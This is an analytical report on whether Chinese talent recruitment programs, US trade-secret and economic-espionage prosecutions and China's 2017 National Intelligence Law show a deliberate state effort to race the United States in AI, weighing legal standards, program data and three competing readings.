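# What Chinese talent programs and AI espionage cases show about China's intent to compete

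## The evidence and the three ways of reading it

US officials and commentators cite Chinese talent recruitment programs, American trade-secret prosecutions and China's National Intelligence Law as evidence that China is racing the United States for artificial intelligence (AI). These are very different kinds of evidence, since the programs are Chinese government policy, the prosecutions are the work of American investigators and courts, and the law binds people and companies in China. Even people who agree that Chinese espionage is real disagree about whether the three together prove a single national intention.

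In a talent recruitment program, a government pays scientists, engineers or founders abroad to bring their work to its country, full time or part time. China's best-known program, Thousand Talents, began in 2008, and the government has since renamed and replaced it. Recruitment remains a national priority. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that over the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants. Hiring a scientist is not stealing, so anyone arguing that the programs have a hostile purpose must also show that they reward people for bringing an employer's secrets with them.

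The prosecutions look like harder evidence, because each one documents a particular act. The most prominent AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury convicted him in January 2026, but the judge acquitted him of the espionage counts in August. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a Justice Department press release from the day after the verdict, quotes an FBI assistant director who placed the theft within "today's high-stakes race to dominate the field of artificial intelligence".

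China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, obliges organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work in accordance with law. In the argument about racing, the law links private companies to the state. If any Chinese firm or engineer must help the intelligence services on request, then the state can also get whatever reaches a private company. This inference concerns the state's access and leaves open what the state wants.

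Officials made the case most fully on June 25, 2026, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement on Malign CCP Influence* (2026), John Moolenaar listed economic espionage, talent recruitment programs, blackmail and covert influence networks as parts of a single campaign by the Chinese Communist Party. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued at greater length in *Statement for the Record* (2026), describing a "highly orchestrated" effort to steal secrets that would let China leapfrog the United States in AI and other key technologies. Neither prepared statement mentions the National Intelligence Law. A month later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI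 labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

The intelligence agencies' own judgment is more guarded in some years than in others. In the 2025 threat assessment, which Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* quotes, they concluded that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, the target year of China's own 2017 AI plan. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the phrase "the most capable competitor" from the 2026 edition. That phrase describes China's strength and does not imply that China is running a campaign of theft.

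### Three readings

*Deliberate racing* is the reading that the Chinese state directs the acquisition of AI technology in order to overtake the United States. It is possible to accept that the state directs the acquisition but reject the claim that its aim is to overtake the United States. *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2025) comes close to this position. The testimony, given to a Senate committee on Chinese industrial espionage by a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing is winning "because it isn't racing" and is playing a different game altogether.

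*Ordinary technology acquisition* is the reading that firms, individuals and the state acquire foreign technology for profit and development, as other catching-up economies have done. Catching up in this way can include a good deal of theft. The Chinese government's own account is much more flattering. In Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson credited the country's advances in AI and semiconductors to the "dedicated efforts" of Chinese researchers and companies. The spokesperson was answering Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, who had called Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for American espionage. Because Washington also defends spying on a rival's companies, an instance of such spying doesn't show a plan to overtake anyone without more detail.

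*Inflated prosecution* is the reading that US cases overstate wrongdoing or state involvement, and so are weak evidence of China's intent. Prosecutors may charge a scientist who stole nothing, or charge a real thief as if the thief were working for a government. John Yang (2026), in *Testimony of John C. Yang*, made this argument at the June hearing on behalf of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group. Yang told the committee that suspicion based on ethnicity had too often replaced evidence, above all under the China Initiative, a Justice Department program from 2018 to 2022 that prioritized economic espionage and related cases linked to China. Yang did not dispute that Chinese espionage is a real problem, but asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", as Magnier (2026) reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*.

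Yang's position is coherent because inflated prosecution is compatible with either of the other readings. Deliberate racing and ordinary acquisition are rival claims about China, while inflated prosecution is a claim about the quality of American evidence. China could be bent on overtaking the United States even if the Justice Department keeps charging the wrong people. A collapsed prosecution mostly removes one piece of evidence about China's intent and does not prove that its aims are modest.

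### Whose intent

Much of the confusion comes from the word "deliberate", which can describe a person, a firm or a state. A person may want money or a better career, a firm may want a product it can sell, and a state may want a strategic lead over a rival. Evidence that one of them acted deliberately does not show that another did.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an American AI company copies the source code of a program that schedules work across thousands of chips, gives the files harmless names, and takes them to a startup in Hangzhou that has offered the engineer a senior job and a tenth of its shares. The startup wants the code because a customer is waiting and writing it from scratch would take a year. The renamed files show that the engineer acted on purpose, and the startup did too. But no one in the Chinese state asked for the code or knew that it existed.

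If the city subsidizes AI startups, including this one, public policy has made the engineer's new job more attractive, but a startup that wrote its own code would have received the same subsidy. If an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, asked for that particular program, or if a ministry paid on delivery, the theft had a state purpose, though that purpose might still be to keep up with the United States and not to pass it. Because the stolen files are identical in every version, an inference about China has to rest on the messages, payments and instructions around them.

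Evidence often supports only part of the case for state intent. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of mass distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than government direction. The gains it describes, shorter development times and cheaper training, would appeal to any AI company, whatever its government thought.

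Shedd, who defends the racing view, accepts that China relies on "a decentralized collection method" and that the profit motive is part of it, but holds that broader strategic goals guide the whole effort. On this account, the state doesn't need to ask anyone to steal, because ambitious people respond to what it says it values. Some thefts may well happen this way. But if a theft by someone acting alone and for money counts as evidence of state strategy, it is hard to say what theft would count against it. The argument needs evidence of a link between the incentive and the crime, such as a program that favors applicants who promise to bring an employer's designs.

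### What US law makes prosecutors prove

American law treats stealing trade secrets for private gain and stealing them for a state as separate crimes, and most of the court evidence depends on which crime a case involves. The U.S. Code defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information, in any form, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Reasonable measures would ordinarily include limiting access and telling employees that the material is confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). The two conditions exclude published papers but usually cover source code kept behind a company login.

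When people change jobs, there is a fine line between their own knowledge and their former employer's trade secrets. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, even facts an employee memorized at work can be trade secrets if they meet the definition. But people may still use their "lawfully developed knowledge, skill, or abilities", according to a Justice Department manual quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and the law treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as proper. An engineer who moves to Shanghai may take ten years of experience in chip design but not the design files.

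The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offenses, which now stand next to each other in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind, including strategic, tactical or reputational |
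| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant must intend it or know it will follow | Not required |
| The act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving the secret, or attempting or conspiring to do so | The same |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it | Not required |
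| Maximum for a person | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Maximum fine for an organization | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

Fines can go higher still, to twice the gain or loss from the crime. The row on who is to benefit is the one that matters for the argument about China. A foreign instrumentality is a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A Chinese company is not one merely because it is Chinese, though the Congressional Research Service expects "a casual reader" to think so. To convict the engineer in the invented case above of theft under § 1832, prosecutors need to prove only the copying and the purpose behind it. To convict under § 1831, they would also need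 evidence that the engineer meant the code to benefit some arm of the Chinese government, or knew that it would.

A conviction for economic espionage also proves less than the name suggests, because the crime depends on what the defendant intended or knew, and the intended benefit need not arrive. A thief who hopes, without any prompting, to sell a design to a state-owned company could fit the statute even if that company never heard of the plan. Judges may look for more than this. A comment attached to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* advises courts to use that instruction where there is "evidence of foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity", which is much closer to state direction than anything in the statute.

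### What each reading predicts

Evidence helps decide between two readings only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Statisticians call the ratio of these probabilities the likelihood ratio. Even an alarming fact doesn't help if it is about equally probable under both readings. The readings may predict different answers to four questions.

| | Deliberate racing | Ordinary acquisition | Inflated prosecution |
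|---|---|---|---|
| Who initiates the transfer? | A state body or its go-between, asking for something specific | An employee or firm after pay, a post or a product | Often nobody; the file shows routine academic or business ties |
| Who receives the technology? | State laboratories, the military, or firms under instruction | Commercial firms, often the defendant's own startup | Nobody, or an open research partner |
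| Which technologies? | Those that decide who leads in AI, such as advanced chips and model weights | Whatever is profitable and hard to make at home | Whatever investigators have chosen to look at |
| How do charges fare? | Prosecutors can prove economic espionage, at least sometimes | Theft charges succeed; espionage charges are rare or fail | Dropped charges, acquittals, pleas to minor offenses |

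Who initiates is probably the most informative question, since a documented request from an official is hard to explain as private enterprise. The recipient's identity is less informative than one might expect. The Chinese state owns a large part of the economy, so a thief with purely commercial motives will often have a state-owned customer in mind. The National Intelligence Law does not help, because if it turns every Chinese company into a potential arm of the state, then every theft has a state recipient, and the recipient's identity cannot distinguish racing from ordinary business.

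The choice of technology is an even weaker guide to intent, because advanced AI chips are useful to both companies and armies. Shedd's list of China's targets includes aerospace, self-driving systems and agricultural seeds. That breadth fits a country catching up in every field at least as well as it fits a sprint for AI, although Shedd reads it as a plan to capture all markets.

A proven espionage count, with a record of officials giving instructions, would be strong evidence of deliberate racing. A failed one is much weaker evidence against it, since a competent intelligence service tries to leave nothing that a prosecutor could show a jury. In FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), published before the acquittal in the Ding case, the analyst Jack Burnham acknowledged that prosecutions for Chinese economic espionage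 often have a lower success rate than others under similar statutes. He attributed this to the difficulty of proving that a defendant meant to benefit Beijing directly. That difficulty would arise whether the state had hidden its role or had never been involved.

Some evidence comes from outside American courts. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, oversees a working group that the ministry created to help Chinese firms obtain advanced chips, including by smuggling, and to gather intelligence on the chip industry. If the account is right, the state itself took the initiative, and criticism of American prosecutors does not weaken this evidence. But part of the effort concerns chips, which are goods rather than secrets. US export controls keep the best chips from Chinese buyers, so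 China's government has reason to smuggle them whether it hopes to overtake the United States or only to stop falling further behind.

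## How China's talent recruitment programs work and what they have delivered

China advertised its Thousand Talents program, unlike the chip-buying group at the Ministry of State Security. The Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages senior appointments across the party and the state, launched the program in 2008. In Xinhua's *China tries to lure overseas talent* (2009), the department's spokesman invited specialists of any nationality to apply and promised each recruit 1 million yuan (then about $146,000), medical care and a pension.

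The party took charge of recruitment because earlier efforts had disappointed its leaders. Zweig, Kang and Wang (2022), in *The Best are yet to Come*, trace these efforts to 1995, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization, set up the Hundred Talents program for scientists abroad. The Changjiang Scholars program for universities followed in 1998. Party leaders thought the best people were not coming back, and a coordinating group they created in 2003 had only limited success. Li Yuanchao, then head of the party's Organization Department, designed Thousand Talents to offer more, including salaries that reflected overseas pay, jobs for spouses and schooling for children.

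### From first contact to contract

The first candidates had to be 55 or younger and hold a rank equivalent to professor, or a senior post at a well-known international company or bank. People who had developed technologies or patents, or had founded a business abroad, could also apply. A call publicized by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2010) was for people who could solve key technical problems or had developed products with good market prospects. These criteria favor people with valuable knowledge, as most employers' criteria do, but they do not require candidates to supply a current employer's documents.

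*Detailed Rules for the “Thousand Talents Program” High-Level Foreign Expert Project* (2020) describes how the program recruits foreign experts without Chinese ancestry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it from a 2011 party notice. A Chinese employer reaches a preliminary understanding with the candidate and files a recruitment report with a provincial or ministry office. The State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs then has specialists evaluate the candidate, a second panel reviews the case, and a central working group makes the final decision. The employer signs a work contract only after that decision. If the expert breaks the contract, the state can end the funding and recover part of what it has paid.

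In this track, a university, institute or company that wants to fill a post applies to the state, which chooses among the requests and pays. In the program's first years, individuals could also write directly to several state bodies. The national foreign-expert programs of 2019 and 2020, which CSET (2023) summarizes, accepted applications only from Chinese employers. Because employers make the requests and the state funds them, it can be hard to tell who initiated a transfer. A ministry can create the demand for foreign expertise without choosing the person or the technology.

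The program had several tracks that required very different commitments. The table combines the foreign-expert rules with the youth-track conditions in Beijing Review (2011) and a national call for applications, Hunan University of Science and Technology's *2016 年国家“千人计划”申报工作的通知* (2016).

| Track | Who could apply | Time in China |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time innovators | People not yet working full time in China, or who had begun within the past year | Full time for at least three years |
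| Part-time innovators | Specialists, including those without Chinese ancestry, who would come for short periods | At least two months a year for three years or more |
| Youth | Scientists and engineers of 40 or under with a doctorate from a well-known foreign university and over three years of research work abroad | Full time |
| Entrepreneurs | People back in China for no more than six years, with a company two to five years old | Already returned |
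| Foreign experts | People without Chinese ancestry, up to the age of 65 | At least nine months a year for three years or more |

The research money could exceed the personal payment. Foreign experts received 1 million yuan from the central government, and their employers had to add 3 million to 5 million for research. Recruits on the youth track got 500,000 yuan for themselves and 1 million to 3 million in research grants over three years, according to Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2011). The 2016 call prioritized core technologies and "disruptive" research but also sought specialists in environmental law, diplomacy and psychology.

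Zweig and colleagues calculated that the main scheme had selected 1,723 scientists and academics by 2013. CSET's *The Youth Thousand Talent Plans and China’s Military* identified another 3,586 people who won youth awards between 2011 and 2018, two thirds of whom worked in the United States at the time. About 300 of them, or 8%, received offers from 11 institutions that belong to China's defense industry or have close ties with it. A clear majority had offers from leading civilian universities. Civilian universities can do military research too, so the military may have benefited from more than that 8%. But if the main purpose had been to staff weapons laboratories, a much larger share would probably have gone there directly.

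### Why so many came part time

Recruits initially had to spend at least six months a year in China. Too few people signed up, so Li accepted a part-time option, and by 2010 two months a year was enough. Of the 501 people who had joined by the summer of 2011, about three quarters were academics and researchers, and nearly three quarters of those came part time.

Zweig and colleagues tested whether the part-timers were also the better scientists. They collected CVs for 733 Thousand Talents scholars and 248 Changjiang scholars and compared their publications, adjusting for age, sex, field and the year each joined. One measure was the h-index. A scientist with ten papers cited at least ten times each has an h-index of at least 10. Part-timers in both programs had h-indexes roughly 80% higher than full-time Changjiang scholars with similar characteristics. Full-time Thousand Talents recruits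 did no better than full-time Changjiang scholars. Part of the gap may reflect the advantages of keeping a foreign post, such as better networks and more publishing in international journals, rather than greater ability. The result still fits officials' fear that the strongest people would not move home for good.

A lack of money hindered the programs less than the party's inability to make the institutions it funded welcome the newcomers. In a 2011 survey commissioned by the Organization Department, returnees complained that grants depended on personal connections, that administrators interfered and that they had to share their award money with local colleagues. At a 2012 meeting attended by two of the researchers, the president of a university in Dalian told Li that the recruits' large salaries and privileges were demoralizing locally trained staff. When Li pressed, the president admitted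 that a third of the faculty held degrees from that same university.

Part-time posts worry American officials most because these recruits keep their laboratories in the United States. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) warns that people who move back and forth can transfer technology regularly, perhaps through a laboratory in China that mirrors the American one. The program's history suggests that China accepted shorter stays because too few people would commit to six months a year, not because it planned for such transfers. Yet the concession benefited China, and Chinese officials came to value it. The 2016 call encouraged employers to use talented people without insisting on owning them or on where they lived.

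### Contract terms and the American rules

The published rules for foreign experts do not cover secrecy or the ownership of discoveries, so any such terms would have to be in the employer's contract. In November 2019 the staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise* that some of these contracts had nondisclosure provisions and some required recruits to get Chinese permission before leaving. The investigators argued that the contracts gave scientists reasons to lie on American grant applications, to set up "shadow labs" in China that duplicated their American research and, in some cases, to hand over intellectual property.

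Much of what a recruit agrees to is ordinary. Employers everywhere specify pay, housing and a minimum stay, and many ask for money back from someone who leaves early. An American professor would also recognize a clause giving a Chinese university the patents on work done in its laboratory. But if the professor runs a second laboratory on the same subject in Ohio, two institutions may own the same discovery. A university can reasonably ask a scientist to keep its research plans private, but a clause that stops the scientist from telling an American employer about the job at all serves mainly to hide a conflict.

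The Senate investigation is good evidence that some contracts crossed this line. Its examples cannot show how common such contracts were among thousands of recruits, or whether Beijing or individual universities wrote the worst clauses. Joining a program is not in itself a crime, as CSET has pointed out, but some participants hid their Chinese posts while receiving American research money.

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress turned these concerns into a legal definition. A "malign foreign talent recruitment program" offers someone money, research funding, travel, a title, career advancement or another benefit in exchange for at least one of the following:

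- transferring, without authorization, intellectual property, data or other nonpublic information that a US entity owns or that came from federally funded research;
- having to recruit other researchers or trainees into the program;
- founding a laboratory or company abroad, or taking a job there, in breach of the terms of a federal research award;
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
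- having less capacity to carry out a federal award, or having to do work that substantially overlaps with it;
- having to win funding from the foreign government's agencies, with the foreign institution as the recipient;
- having to leave out the acknowledgment due to the American institution or funding agency;
- having to conceal the arrangement from the funding agency or the employer;
- having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks the terms of a federal award.

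The sponsor must also be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an organization based in one, or an institution or program on Defense Department lists. The act excludes participants in malign programs from federally funded research projects. Since May 2024 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research, has required senior researchers on its grants to certify that they do not belong to a malign program.

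Only the first item on the list is about taking secrets. A professor who spends each summer in Nanjing on a project that overlaps with a federal grant could be in a malign program without revealing anything confidential. The funding rules hardly affect a scientist who gives up an American post and moves to China for good, even though China gains more of that scientist's time. Congress wrote the definition to protect research money and the honesty of grant applications. A program that an official calls "malign" in this sense doesn't necessarily exist to steal secrets, let alone to win a race in AI.

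### Less publicity and many successors

By the time Congress passed the act, Thousand Talents no longer officially existed under that name. The Chinese government began deleting online references to it in 2018, according to the Senate investigators, and in 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology absorbed the program and the agency that ran it. CSET's list of national programs marks each Thousand Talents track as "absorbed" and a High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Program, established in 2019, as active.

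China may have removed its recruits' names from the internet to hide theft, or because the recruits had begun to attract investigators for any reason. The timing favors the second explanation, since China had publicized the awards for a decade and became secretive only when American scrutiny came. During that decade universities posted the winners' names, which is how Zweig and CSET could count them. Because of the secrecy, outsiders know much less about the programs of the 2020s than about those of the 2010s.

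One successor appears to be Qiming, or "Enlightenment". JST (2023), from Japan's science and technology agency, lists it with Thousand Talents among the programs for attracting people from overseas. Reliable details are scarce. *Support and guarantee policies*, on the anonymous, undated website China Talents Plan, lists payments of 1 million yuan for innovators and entrepreneurs and 500,000 yuan for younger recruits. Thousand Talents paid the same amounts, so if these figures are right, Qiming looks like the old program with a new name. Strider's *The Quiet Rebranding of China’s Global Talent Pipeline* also argues that China rebranded Thousand Talents rather than ending it. Strider sells intelligence on such programs, so it has a commercial interest in portraying them as a threat, but the official record of absorption and replacement also supports this view.

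Much recruitment is local, and local governments publish their terms. Shanghai's Pudong district offers young scientists from overseas 500,000 yuan and a monthly housing subsidy of 3,000 yuan if they commit to three years of full-time work, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guide for the 2025 Pudong 'Pearl Talent Plan' direct recognition channel* (2025). The city's Qingpu district will pay up to 5 million yuan toward a home, according to the municipal government's *Measures to attract global talents for Shanghai's Qingpu district* (2024). On its investment website, Select Shandong, Shandong province offers its most distinguished recruits "flexible" terms of two months' work a year. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, describes local governments racing to launch such schemes. In much of this recruitment, Chinese cities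 are competing with each other as well as with other countries.

Some local programs state their technological goals explicitly. Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology's *广东省工业和信息化厅关于组织 2025 年省级有关人才专项项目榜单挂榜及动员人才揭榜的通知* (2025) lists 193 problems that companies in the province, which includes Shenzhen, needed solved, and invites talented people to compete for them. The problems cover AI, car parts, new materials and energy storage, among other fields, and a separate notice was to follow for chips. Applicants work through a company and need not come from abroad. Those in the senior category should be able to break foreign monopolies or overcome existing technical limits. This is direct evidence that a provincial government wants to end its dependence on foreign technology, although a province can want that without planning to overtake the United States.

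In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa, which lets young foreigners with science and technology degrees apply without sponsorship from a Chinese employer. The visa doesn't come with a salary or laboratory, so it widens the pool of possible recruits more than it changes the programs. For AI, the most ambitious plan of 2026 may be the "New Thousand Talents Program" proposed by Beijing's city government. According to Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, the program aims to recruit 1,000 top scientists in AI and several other fields, mostly from the United States and Europe. But The Straits Times found in 2026 that China was still struggling to recruit foreign AI researchers.

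### What the recruits achieved

The best study of the programs' results, *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful...* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023), compared 399 scientists who accepted youth-track awards between 2011 and 2013 with 73 who turned them down. Those who declined make an unusually good comparison group because the program had judged them worth recruiting too.

*Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a study summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center on China's economy, reports that scientists who declined the program's offers had stronger records than those who accepted. They had published 2.93 papers a year, compared with 2.39. The program appealed most to scientists who did not yet have their own laboratories. Of those who declined, 89% already had faculty jobs overseas, compared with 14% of those who accepted.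 Returnees still ranked in the top 15% of young, active researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames.

Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early performance who had stayed abroad. The returnees published 27% more papers overall and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually belongs to the head of the laboratory in science and engineering. The last-author ratio fell to 1.4 once the researchers accounted for funding and team size. Matching cannot remove every difference between people who move and people who stay, and paper counts are a rough measure of scientific value. Even so, the results suggest that China gave capable young scientists money, students and independence sooner than other countries would have. The advantage was greatest in chemistry and the life sciences, where equipment and large teams matter most,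 so it may not carry over to AI.

Few foreigners without Chinese roots took part in the youth track, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. The track mostly brought home Chinese scientists who had trained abroad. They brought back mainly skills, which American law lets people take from one job to the next.

### Where China's AI researchers come from

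DeepSeek, one of the companies that US agencies accuse of mass distillation, has the best-documented workforce of any Chinese AI company. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* traced the careers of the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers, and was able to establish the histories of 201 of them. According to Stanford's Hoover Institution, which published the study in 2025, 171 of the 201 were then at Chinese institutions and 15 had American employers. Only 49 had ever held a research position in the United States, most of them for a year or less.

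An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) extends the analysis to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and the other 126 had some experience elsewhere. Even if a government program had recruited all 126, which is very unlikely, state recruitment would account for less than half of the 271. The true share is probably far smaller, because some of the 126 now work outside China and others returned for reasons that don't depend on a subsidy, such as wanting to build an AI company there. Zhilin Yang, for example, founded Moonshot AI in China after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*

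Foreign training may matter more than these totals imply. Most DeepSeek researchers were trained in China, but only ten of the 31 people in its core team, who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers, had purely Chinese careers, a smaller proportion than in the group as a whole. The 80 authors with an American affiliation were the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China. Other companies may hire differently.

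The wider flow of scientists also suggests that state recruitment has had a modest effect. Of the Chinese citizens who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 2017 and 2019, 83% were still there in 2023, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy. These graduates finished when Thousand Talents was at or near its height. The figure covers all of science and engineering, and AI researchers may be more or less likely to stay.

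More recently, American policy and China's own growth may have done more than recruitment to keep researchers in China. According to a Stanford report cited by Fortune (2026), the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The United States still gains more AI scholars than it loses, and it has more AI researchers than any other country. But Chinese universities now produce very large numbers of graduates who never go abroad and so don't need to be recruited.

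Home-grown training therefore explains more of China's AI workforce than state recruitment does. The two overlap somewhat, because the professors whom Thousand Talents brought back lead research groups and teach, so some engineers with purely Chinese careers probably learned from them. Expanding Chinese universities was also state policy. Decades of spending on those universities, which involved no American secrets, may be better evidence than Thousand Talents that the Chinese government has worked hard to catch up in AI.

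### What a program or an application can prove

Thousand Talents shows that the Chinese state wants foreign-trained experts and will pay for them. Its documents describe the purpose as modernization and becoming a "talent superpower". We would expect such a program whether China was deliberately racing its rivals or just acquiring talent in the ordinary way, so its existence does little to show which. The program also began nine years before China published its national AI plan.

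Chinese officials defend the programs as normal international practice, and other countries' behavior largely supports that claim. *Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) lists Israel, Mexico and South Korea among the governments that have tried to bring their scientists home, and describes the evidence that such efforts work as "limited and inconclusive". Canada launched its Excellence Research Chairs in 2008, the same year as Thousand Talents, offering universities up to C$10 million over seven years for each leading researcher they attracted. That is several times what China promised a foreign expert. The comparison is a good defense of paying people to move, but it does not excuse contracts that encourage scientists to deceive an employer or secretly duplicate its research.

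A recruitment program can also serve strategic ends without theft. Fu and colleagues studied an association that Communist Party members and activists founded in the United States in 1949 to persuade Chinese scientists to go home. Each additional member near a university raised Chinese science graduates' yearly chance of returning by about 0.3 percentage points, or 3.6% of the usual rate. Over a third of the Chinese students and scholars then in America had returned by the late 1950s, and their knowledge helped China build nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. So recruitment can be normal and still harm a rival. But the Chinese state has recruited scientists for strategic purposes, among others, since long before the AI race, so we can't tell from the practice alone what it wants from AI now.

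In the restrictive contracts from the Senate investigation, some Chinese institutions put their own claims above a scientist's duties to an American employer. These contracts come closer to linking recruitment with theft, but most of the published criteria reward achievement, experience and a willingness to move.

One person's application to a talent program is weak evidence of the Chinese state's intent, although prosecutors have used such applications. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, applied to a program in Shanghai, and Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets, also sought Chinese talent awards. Applicants are asking for money, so they write what they think reviewers want to read. An engineer applying in Guangdong who promises to break a foreign monopoly, for example, is repeating a phrase from the official conditions. The promise may help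 show that the engineer knew the work would benefit a Chinese government, which matters under the economic espionage statute. But the officials who receive the application may not know that the technology belongs to someone else, and they may turn the application down.

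## What China's National Intelligence Law requires

China's National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies demand help from companies and individuals, whereas talent programs have to persuade people, usually with money. The duty to help is broad, but lawyers disagree about how far it extends. The law contains no instruction to steal, although The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, describes it as an announcement that the Communist Party would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world.

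The legislature's standing committee passed the law on June 27, 2017. The law originated separately from the national AI plan that China published the same year. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Murray Scot Tanner (2017) places it in a series of security statutes that began with counterespionage in 2014 and later covered terrorism, cybersecurity and foreign nongovernmental organizations. One of these, the National Security Law of 2015, already required citizens and organizations to give the security services, the police and the military "necessary support and assistance", according to the legal website China Justice Observer.

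### The duty and its limits

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies, when they are working lawfully, to require the organizations and citizens concerned to provide necessary help.

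Other articles make that power easier to use by letting officers enter restricted places, question people and inspect files (Article 16), and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings (Article 17). Article 12 also lets the agencies form cooperative relationships with people and organizations and entrust work to them, so an officer who wants a company's help can hire it instead of ordering it to help.

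Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or to disclose trade secrets and personal information, and Article 31 makes them liable to punishment if they do.

The state also honors people who make major contributions to intelligence work, protects helpers and their close relatives from danger, resettles them if necessary and compensates them for lost property. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks a warning, up to 15 days' detention, dismissal on the intelligence agency's recommendation or, if the obstruction amounts to a crime, prosecution. The law sets no fine for companies. A summary by China Justice Observer (2020) shows that the agencies kept their power to require help after an amendment took effect on April 27, 2018.

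### A request to an AI company

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs a chatbot with users in China and abroad, and an officer from the provincial state security department asks for one foreign user's conversations. Only three kinds of agency can use the law: state security organs such as the officer's department, the intelligence arms of the police, and military intelligence. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* explains that only the Central Military Commission can direct military intelligence. Neither the city office that subsidizes the company nor a talent program has any power under this law. They would have to use other laws, or the company's need for their money.

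The officer can cite Article 14 for the request and Article 16 for inspecting the files. Article 16 requires officers to follow state rules and have the right documents, but the law does not require a judge's approval. If the conversations are on a server in China, the company has little room to object. In *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yuan Yang, 2019), a partner at a Beijing law firm says Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, "cannot refuse" because several laws require companies to cooperate.

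The consequences of refusing are less clear. Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation website China Law Translate, argued in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024) that Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own and that penalties apply only to obstruction. Tanner had pointed out in 2017 that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to help. A manager who declines to help might therefore have committed no offense, or might be detained for two weeks. The company could also lose subsidies or official goodwill, which may worry its owners more than the penalties in Article 28.

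The company could complain under Article 27, which gives everyone the right to report officers who exceed their powers, requires the authorities to investigate promptly and forbids retaliation. But as Tanner observed, there is no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it, and companies may have to complain to the agency that made the demand. A partner at another Chinese firm told Yuan Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path". Huawei's lawyers replied that such cases are rare, so a lack of published precedent is normal.

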